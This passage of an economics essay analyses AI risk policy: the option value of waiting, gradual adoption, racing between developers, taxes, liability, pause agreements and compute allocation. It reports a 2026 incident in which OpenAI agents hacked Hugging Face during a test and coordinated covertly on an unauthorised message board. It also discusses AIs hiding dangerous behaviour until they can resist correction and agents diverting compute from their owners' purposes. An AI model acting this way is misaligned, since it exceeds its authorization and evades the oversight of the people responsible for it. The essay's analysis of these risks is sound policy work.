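| Wait, then use it only if it is safe | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 |
| Use it now, and stop if it proves dangerous | 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 9.2 |

A planner who compared only the first two policies would use the AI. If she waits, she gives up the first period's gain of 2 but avoids an expected loss of 5.4 in the second. If she can stop later, however, she has no reason to wait. Waiting and using the AI immediately are equally good when the chance that she will be unable to stop is 37 percent.

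Write p for the probability that the AI is dangerous, G for the gain if it is safe, L for the loss if it is dangerous, and β for the weight on the second period. Waiting is better than irreversible use when

(1 + β)pL > (1 − p)G.

The left side is the expected loss from a dangerous AI over both periods, and the right side is the expected first-period gain from a safe one. With these numbers, the planner waits if p is above about 15 percent. If she had no chance to learn, she would use the AI whenever p was below 25 percent.

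Discounting makes waiting less attractive. If p is 20 percent, she waits only if the second period counts at least a third as much as the first. This requires a discount rate below 11 percent a year if each period lasts ten years, and below 2.7 percent if each lasts 40.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that information can have a positive value even when waiting for it is the wrong choice. If p were 10 percent, the information would be worth 2.7, but waiting for it would mean giving up 6.

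Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD guide's example of climate change, delay avoids irrecoverable spending but allows further warming. If AI were delayed, some people would die before it brought the cures they needed, which is why Bostrom's selfish planner often favors moving quickly.

In Jones's model, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, adopting the AI a year later is as bad as an extra extinction risk of 0.19 percent. If the AI also halves mortality, the figure is 0.64 percent. Suppose that the AI doesn't affect mortality and that the extinction risk is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent. The average risk of 4 percent is below the cutoff of 4.9 percent, so a planner who had to decide today would use the AI. If she could learn the true risk by waiting, she should be willing to wait up to 25 years.

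This is a long time, and it depends on refusing the AI being safe in the meantime.

### Adopting AI one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, let the planner introduce AI gradually. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to AI, whose productivity grows faster. They call it a disaster if AI turns out to have very harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation. In a disaster, every sector that uses AI suffers damage in proportion to the AI's capability, and some of these sectors can't switch back to their old technology.

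In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, its hazard rate λ is 5 percent a year, so it takes 20 years on average. Every year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. After t years, the probability that one is still coming is

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the initial 20 percent. She switches a sector to AI when the extra output this year is larger than

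p(t) × λ × (chance of being stuck) × (present value of the loss if stuck).

The chance of being stuck is one half, and yearly damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output with AI. The least dangerous sectors switch first. With a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2 percent under the old technology, the rule gives the following shares of sectors using AI.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | AI grows 2.6% a year | AI grows 3.8% a year |
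|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. Surprisingly, the faster-growing AI takes longer to reach every sector, about 59 years compared with about 43 for the slower one. One reason is that a more capable AI does more damage, so a sector that gets stuck with it loses more each year. Faster growth also puts more of the AI's total benefit far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years makes little difference.

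This result holds only when damages are large. In sectors where AI would still produce more than it destroys, faster growth speeds up adoption. The result also depends on the discount rate. At 4 percent, a yearly loss that grows by 3.8 percent has a present value of 500 times its first-year amount, against 71 times if it grows by 2.6 percent. At 6 percent, the multiples are only 45 and 29, and the faster-growing AI reaches every sector sooner, in about 24 years against about 31 for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth must eventually slow adoption, but at 6 percent every sector has switched before that happens. The case for caution about a fast-growing AI is therefore strongest when its growth rate is close to the discount rate.

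Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, companies bear the full damage in the safest sector but less than half of it in the most dangerous. Adoption then finishes after about 31 years instead of 43 for the slower-growing AI, and after 40 instead of 59 for the faster-growing one.

Sectors can also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so a sector that should adopt AI last might adopt it first. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption but couldn't correct the order. A government could correct it by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until it knew more, if it could tell which sectors those were.

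### When use itself reveals the danger

In this model, society learns equally fast whether every sector uses AI or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using the AI, so a planner who delays all use learns nothing. If the AI is dangerous, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of its possible uses that go ahead.

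Return to the two-period example and suppose that the planner can stop later. Let b be the benefit of using the AI and d the gross damage if it is dangerous, so that b is 10 and d is 40, for a net loss of 30. She should use the AI everywhere at once if

p < (1 + β)b / (d + βb),

which is about 39 percent here. If p is 30 percent, using the AI brings an expected loss of 2 in the first period. But there is a 70 percent chance that it proves safe, and this makes the second period worth 6.3 in expectation. The planner accepts the initial loss as the price of the information.

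If she can't stop, she may do best to use the AI in some places and not in others. The table compares all four cases.

| Chance that the AI is dangerous | Time reveals it, she can stop | Time reveals it, she can't stop | Use reveals it, she can stop | Use reveals it, she can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Use now | Use now | Use now | Use now |
| 20% | Use now | Wait | Use now | 69% of uses now |
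| 27% | Wait | Wait | Use now | 45% of uses now |
| 35% | Wait | Wait | Use now | Never use |
| 45% | Wait | Wait | Never use | Never use |

(The January 2024 version of the paper misprints two of the formulas behind the last two columns. These figures come from solving the model again.)

Learning through use therefore favours earlier adoption when the planner is fairly pessimistic, but not so pessimistic that the expected harm from experimenting outweighs the value of what she would learn. When she is more optimistic and can't stop using the technology later, the chance to learn leads her to hold back some uses.

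Economists had the same dispute about land in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but they argued that biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. They added that the amount of development needed before people learn anything matters. If a trial covering 5 percent of an AI's uses revealed everything, it would be worth 7.0 in the example with p at 20 percent and no way to stop. That is close to the 7.2 from learning by waiting, and well above the 4.3 that the planner gets when she has to allow 69 percent of uses.

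Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether an AI can be released to the public immediately or must first go through a restricted trial. After the trial, the regulator would release the AI or withdraw it.

Gans doubts that tests can reveal every kind of harm. A laboratory can check how an AI performs in a medical device, but it is harder to predict how millions of people will change their behaviour in response to a new social media algorithm. He also finds that preparing for harm can reduce the need to experiment, because a government that can limit the damage from a dangerous AI and withdraw it later has less to gain from discovering the danger early.

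### An adaptive speed limit

People probably learn about AI both by using it and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, an AI company decides in each period how far to scale up its technology, and can never scale it back. The two kinds of learning can interact, because a side effect may become visible only after a large system has been running for some time.

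A regulator wants to maximise society's welfare, but the company may know more than she does. It is also more willing to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale the technology may reach in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far she would scale the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information, and she revises it as she learns more. The company may scale more slowly, and it pays no tax if it stays within the cap.

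In the two-period example, with learning through use and no way to stop, she would first cap AI at 69 percent of uses. She would then raise the cap to 100 percent if no harm appeared, and allow no further growth if it did. A company that bore only half of the net loss if the AI proved dangerous would prefer to use it everywhere from the start.

The paper's main theorem is that no policy, including any tax in the model, has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. A policy's worst case is the lowest expected welfare for society across all combinations of what the company might learn and the risk-loving preferences the model allows it to have.

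The proof has two parts. First, the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator can't do better than the path she would choose herself, so no policy can guarantee society more than the value of that path.

The speed limit guarantees at least this value. If a company goes as fast as the limit allows, it follows the regulator's own path. It would go more slowly only if it had seen bad news or wanted to keep its options open in case bad news arrived. Since the company is more willing than society to take risks, any reason strong enough to slow it down also justifies going slower from society's point of view.

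A second theorem covers technologies with a finite number of possible scales. Among the policies that give this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has a reason to replace it partway through. Without this property, a company might change its behaviour now to get weaker rules later.

The guarantee protects society against what the regulator doesn't know about the company, but not against her mistakes about the technology. If she thinks the chance of danger is 5 percent when the evidence supports 50 percent, she will set the limit too high. The model also has only one company. If there were several, one that saw bad news might keep going for fear of losing to a rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it, and how to enforce it.

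### What survivors can learn about extinction

All these models assume that someone will be alive to use the information. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, points out that people learned to manage danger by trial and error, from disasters such as epidemics, earthquakes and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. These disasters left survivors who could do better next time, but extinction would leave none.

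This removes much of the case for learning through use. Gans's planner can try a dangerous AI for one period because she can withdraw it in the next. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and for these his argument is reasonable. But suppose the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's example were extinction, and it could happen only if people used the AI. Twenty years of safe use would lower the chance that the AI is dangerous from 20 to 8 percent, but the chance of extinction during those years would be 13 percent.

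Gradual adoption may not help much either. It works in their model because the damage depends on how many sectors use AI, but a system that escaped human control might threaten everyone even if only 3 percent of the economy used it. In that case, slowing the development of the most powerful systems would protect people better than slowing their adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can apply to development, but the regulator can tighten it in time only if it can see the danger before the danger becomes fatal.

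Information about extinction therefore has to come from research or from smaller failures. How much comfort people should take from a lack of failures depends on how likely a dangerous AI is to cause one first. Let w be the probability that a dangerous AI would have given a survivable warning by now. If there has been no warning, the chance of danger falls from p to

p(1 − w) / (1 − pw).

Starting from 20 percent, it falls to 2 percent if w is 90 percent, but only to 18 percent if w is 10 percent.

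In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. The lack of significant harm is good evidence about everyday harms but much weaker evidence about extinction, particularly if a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

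Research doesn't have to be very reliable to justify a delay. In the earlier case, the extinction risk is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent. If a year of tests might expose the higher risk but would never raise a false alarm, waiting for the results is worthwhile when the tests have more than about a 7 percent chance of exposing it. The delay achieves nothing if nobody does the research. Tests on today's models may also reveal little about later ones, though Gan finds that researchers should wait for stronger models only if these make research more productive and earlier findings would have lost some of their value.

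### Were the incidents of 2026 a warning?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible warning shots, including a small disaster, an AI that slowly acquires resources, and an AI that tries and fails to do something its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's agents did something of this kind during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board.

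One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and communicating and hiding information helped them do it. That explanation is hardly reassuring, because far more harmful actions might help a more capable system complete its task.

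The attack is evidence of extinction risk only if it was more likely in a world where AI will threaten humanity than in one where it won't. Nobody knows how much more likely it was, if at all. If it was three times as likely, someone who put the risk at 10 percent should now put it at 25 percent. If it was equally likely in both, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

In models where society learns by waiting, tests are harmless, but in this case a test led to an attack on another company. Testers of very capable systems may face some of the same danger as users, so learning in a laboratory is not always a safe alternative to learning through use.

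How much people learn from the attack also depends on whether they find its cause. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR, the research organisation where two of the investigators work, wants such investigations to establish whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs produced the behaviour. If a developer trained its agents to stop the visible misbehaviour but left the cause in place, a dangerous system would be less likely to show warning signs, and people would learn less from a year without visible incidents.

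People can also learn from smaller events. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI collect reports of near misses, as other safety-critical fields do, and change their tests and rules in response. Learning this way does much less harm than learning from disasters, and it raises w because more early signs reach someone who can act on them.

Information has no option value if it can't change anyone's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI as capable as people, in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, even if a warning shot convinces the competitors that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, they keep racing unless it also changes their payoffs, for example by leading to legal liability. A planner who learns that an AI is too dangerous can refuse to build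 it, but a company in this race expects a rival to build it anyway.

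## When competition makes developers spend too little on safety

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI, and the first to succeed earns $1 trillion. Each can be careful or fast. The risk of extinction is 2 percent if both are careful, 6 percent if one is fast and 10 percent if both are. Companies working at the same speed are equally likely to win, but a fast company beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. If humanity dies out, neither company earns anything. Each company's expected profit is then as follows:

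| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $490 billion | $188 billion |
| Company is fast | $752 billion | $450 billion |

A company earns $262 billion more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both are fast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each then expects $450 billion, whereas each would have expected $490 billion if both had been careful.

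Together the companies lose $80 billion by racing, which is only a tiny part of the harm. At $10 million per life, eight extra percentage points of extinction risk cost the population of the United States $272 trillion, or 3,400 times as much. The value of a statistical life may be a poor guide to risks this large, but it would have to overstate the harm by a factor of thousands for the two losses to be equal.

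A company can't charge the world for making AI safer. Safety is a public good, meaning everyone, including the company's rivals, benefits from it whether or not they pay. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, adds that future generations can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. It argues that innovation tilts towards dangerous capabilities because a company keeps much of the profit from capability, while the benefits of defence spill over to others.

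### More teams and more information

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, calls e "enmity". When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

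Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It will therefore undercut the leader whenever es is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

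If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), where n is the number of teams. If nobody knows even that, every team chooses μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1 in any of the three cases. With e = 1 and μ = 4, so that differences in skill can matter more than precautions, the risks of disaster are:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
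|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams and more information both raise the risk of disaster here. If a team doesn't know how it compares with its rivals, it has to allow for the possibility that it will win without giving up safety, and its precautions would then determine whether there is a disaster. But a team that knows it is nearly level with a rival can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

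Neither result always holds. If skill matters less (μ = 1) and e is still 1, learning about rivals does not increase the risk once teams know their own capability. If teams hardly mind losing, adding a third team can make the race slightly safer, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can therefore be more cautious.

### Racing for something not worth having

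In Armstrong's model, a team's payoff never falls below zero, so no team has reason to wish the race had never started. In the analysis by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety as more companies enter. Above a critical market size, building the AI has a negative expected value even for the companies, so they would be better off without the race, but they race anyway.

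Suppose, for example, that the winner earns 100 and every company loses an existing business worth 50 if there is a catastrophe.

| Number of companies | Risk of catastrophe | Each company's expected gain from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40 |
| 4 | 20% | 10 |
| 6 | 30% | −3 |

With six companies, each would prefer that nobody built the AI. But a company that withdrew would expect to lose 14 instead of 3 if the risk fell only to 28 percent, because it would still suffer in a catastrophe and could not win the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). She and her colleagues think this may explain why some AI leaders ask for stronger regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that applied to every company would relieve each of the pressure to keep up.

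Giving each company more resources always makes the AI arrive sooner. It also makes the AI less likely to cause a catastrophe on arrival if the market is below the critical size, and more likely to if the market is above it. A plausible reason is that companies in a small market expect to gain from the race, so one that expects a quick result has less need to cut safety to win. Above the critical size, companies expect a loss from staying in the race, and faster rivals make that loss come sooner.

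### Private reasons to be careful

Companies have selfish reasons to avoid extinction. A company worth $1 trillion should be willing to pay $10 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point, even if its owners care only about its value. An extra $100 million for safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points. The whole world spent about that much on AI safety in 2024, by the rough estimate given earlier. If safety research is reasonably effective, selfish companies should be spending much more than they appear to.

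Fear of a shared disaster can also slow a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can change their pace of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

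Suppose that a year of racing raises a company's own profits by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and that safety advances half as fast as companies can. If both slow down to the pace of safety, each gives up about 5 percentage points of yearly profit growth. A company that slows down alone gives up 15. With a constant hazard, these two numbers are the cutoffs:

- below 5 percent a year, the companies can't sustain a safe pace and racing is an equilibrium;
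- between 5 and 15 percent, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other;
- above 15 percent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace is.

Faster safety research helps. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the companies' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent, because the companies would give up less growth by waiting for it.

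These hazards are still far higher than society should accept. A company loses one year's profit for each year it doesn't exist, whereas a person loses a year of life worth about six years' consumption. Under Jones's stopping rule, a planner offered the same 5 extra percentage points of growth would refuse a hazard above about 0.8 percent a year. At hazards between 0.8 and 5 percent a year, the companies would race even though the planner would want them to slow down.

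The same logic applies to the two-company example, which is a prisoner's dilemma only because the risks are fairly small. If the risk of extinction were 40 percent with one company being fast and 60 percent with both being fast, a company would earn more by being careful if its rival were careful, but would still be fast if its rival were fast. Each company would then need confidence that the other would be careful more than it would need the threat of punishment. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the danger. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises a paper by Roussel and colleagues, which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

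Markets may provide some discipline even without such fears. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to tasks their owners didn't intend. As useful AI services become scarcer, wages fall and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable. Because the agents also value profits, this gives them a reason to divert less. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, which makes useful work less rewarding for the agents and encourages more diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is weak evidence, particularly because it comes from the kind of system whose behaviour is in doubt.

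Competition can even make companies deploy too slowly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments for free. It also finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike.

Developers probably have the strongest private incentive to prevent failures that customers can see. A company loses business if its AI deletes a client's files, but it gets no such warning about an AI that works well until it causes a catastrophe.

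### How fast companies might race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies how much difference competition could make as three companies move from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. He compares their race with a rule that makes every company devote the same share of its computing power to capability research, set to maximise the companies' joint value.

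The comparison turns on what one more month of delay is worth. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A racing company sets a much higher bar. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and it loses ground in the contest for the prize. Its condition is

reduction in hazard ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

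where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ (kappa) measures how much a lead improves the odds of winning. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075, so that a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The bar is then about 0.75 + 7.5, or 8.3 percentage points, 33 times as high as under the common rule.

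| Case | Length of the transition | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent racing risk is an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries a racing risk of 25 percent, which the common rule lowers to about 4 percent. He assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and chooses κ to produce that share. So we can't use the model to learn whether the contest makes real companies race.

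Delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If it made none, companies wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The common rule maximises the companies' value without counting everyone else's lives, so it isn't the planner's optimum.

### Taxes and liability

A tax smaller than the full harm could change the outcome of the two-company example. A company that switches from careful to fast adds four percentage points to the risk of extinction, which costs Americans $136 trillion, far more than any company could pay. But a charge of just over $262 billion for being fast would make both companies careful. Such a tax would be hard to apply because a government can't easily observe how careful a company is.

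Computing power is easier to tax, but companies use it for safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that restricting resources lowers the risk in a market above the critical size. In a smaller market it raises the risk, because companies with less to spend build a more dangerous AI, though they build it later. They propose instead limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A tax on one sector can also change investment in another. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity therefore raises overall welfare if it falls on one sector and lowers it if it falls on the other.

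*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fee for companies that share computing power and data through an intermediary. Sharing would reduce their rivalry but speed up progress, so the fee has to cover the added risk of catastrophe. The fee could be large, since even a thousandth of a percentage point of extinction risk costs Americans $34 billion.

Nobody can sue after extinction, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability could still deter an unsafe launch. The same failure of control might cause a smaller disaster instead, and a company can't know in advance which it will be. Liability therefore works only if smaller disasters are likely enough. Suppose that a fast company in the example would lose everything after a survivable accident, and that a careful one never has such accidents. A company with a careful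 rival would then stay careful only if a fast company's chance of such an accident were above about 33 percent.

Bankruptcy also limits the penalty for causing harm, since a company can't lose more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses this distortion and compares it to the effects of racing for market dominance. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers checked how companies managed the risk, but no insurer could cover the largest losses.

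### Standards and public money

In the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to produce the best outcome. Combining tests with liability came close when testing was cheap, even if developers couldn't pay for all the damage. This result is less reassuring for extinction than for harms that a trial can reveal.

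A safety standard may also make companies race faster. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. But the companies also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which uses up all that remains. The model probably exaggerates this response, because its companies earn nothing from serving customers and so lose nothing by neglecting them.

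He applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In the model, such audits can lower the risk by improving safety work, but they don't change how much each company gains from getting ahead.

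Public funding for safety research also leads companies to speed up. If the funding made safety research 25 percent more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it would fall only to 66 percent, which is still three quarters of the reduction.

A government could instead build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some markets, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. A public project that put winning the race ahead of safety would just add another competitor.

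Sharing the prize is a more direct way to weaken the motive to race. Under a windfall clause, companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. If this lowered e in Armstrong's model from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams who know each other's capabilities would fall from 45 to 27 percent.

### Mergers, promises and openness

Merging three companies into two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent in Gan's model. A single company would have no rival to beat, but it would still ignore most of the harm to everyone else. In the two-company example, a merged company would lose $80 billion by being fast, but it would be fast anyway if earlier sales were worth more than that. It could also charge customers higher prices, a cost these models leave out.

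A promise by one company reduces risk much less than a rule for all. If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Rivals may respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. With three companies, this happens if the prize is worth less than three times what each company would keep without winning. With four, it happens if the prize is worth less than eight times as much. Dziuda and her colleagues are more hopeful and expect competitors to slow down when one company can make a convincing commitment.

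Publishing all capability research immediately would remove the contest, because nobody could get ahead. Gan finds that companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. He warns that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them. Anyone who wanted to misuse the technology could read them too.

Openness seems to be dangerous in Armstrong's model because teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much caution to give up. It seems to be helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because companies can respond when a rival breaks an understanding. In the earlier example, with a discount rate of 15 percent and a hazard of 6 percent a year, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if each sees the other's progress within about one year. At a hazard of 8 percent, they could tolerate a delay of about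 three years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and report progress before the companies release a model.

### Agreements between countries

A national rule can't slow companies in other countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) finds that some limits on the leading country's companies lower the risk from their own AI but raise the global risk, because a less careful country catches up just when AI is most dangerous. In the paper's model, the follower is six months behind the leader. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. A joint pause of 12 months, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27 percent, and a pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent.

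The 7 percent figure depends on the extreme assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. If the second country carries on and remains dangerous, the same 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

Each country would gain from a pause but might gain more by cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances without an answer, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the other country catches it in time, it is back in the race and gets 1. Let q be the chance of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay when

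3.2 − 2.2q ≤ 2.5,

or when q is at least 32 percent. Inspectors don't need to catch every violation, only enough to make cheating a bad bet. But they have to find it before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

Detecting a violation in time becomes harder as the pause goes on. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but chips keep accumulating during the pause, so it would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Faster detection costs more, and after 18.9 months in the example, it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If both countries also commit to equal safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule it out from the start.

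The payoffs are invented, so these dates show how the terms interact and don't predict how long a real treaty would last. They suggest that a long pause would require limits on the growth of computing power or much cheaper monitoring. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China, about twice as long as the longest agreement in the example.

If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring.

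### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which has campaigned for AI safety more than most of its rivals, narrowed its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the economic models predict. In Armstrong's model, the leading team can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium, a company that is behind always races. But a company might have made the same change merely because it found the promise too costly.

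Companies nevertheless paused some work on their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company said one type of training had stopped for two weeks, and it began releasing its next major model on 3 September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

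These pauses are evidence against the simplest models, in which no company ever slows down while its rivals race. They also show that a warning can change behaviour, at least briefly. They are weaker evidence that companies will give up a race to protect the public, because the pauses followed incidents that exposed the companies to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. A company also loses much less from a pause of a few weeks than from the delays of several years that Gan's common rule would require.

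Many people in the industry asked for joint limits. A July 2026 statement on pacing AI development had 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. According to Axios, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki believed that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

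AI companies' calls for regulation are consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals. They are also consistent with established companies wanting to keep out new competitors, as some critics suspect. Seeing whether the companies support a rule that would reduce their own market share would help distinguish the two motives. Data on how much computing power rivals put into capability research while one company paused would also help, but the White House accord doesn't even require companies to publish their audit results.

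## Dividing computing power between capability and safety research

An AI company that slows down can use its chips to serve customers or to study safety, and how much safety the delay brings depends on that choice. In Jones's spending model, people give up consumption to fund safety while AI advances at its usual speed. The conflict is more direct with chips, because computing time used for safety research usually can't also be used to improve the models or serve customers.

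### The 2026 proposals

The forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the US government four ways to slow AI companies down.

| Option | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That nobody trains better models |
| Minimum shares | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | What the chips are doing |
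| Older research models | Companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Which models help with research |
| Monthly risk cap | Each company may run an existential risk of at most 1% a month | The risk itself |

The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap and the risk cap as the best option, though the hardest to run well. A cap rewards anything that lowers the risk, such as a safer but less efficient design, while the other options mostly reward going slower. But a cap relies on the judgement of assessors. Companies would lobby them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

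A 1 percent cap can also allow a much higher total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 42 percent.

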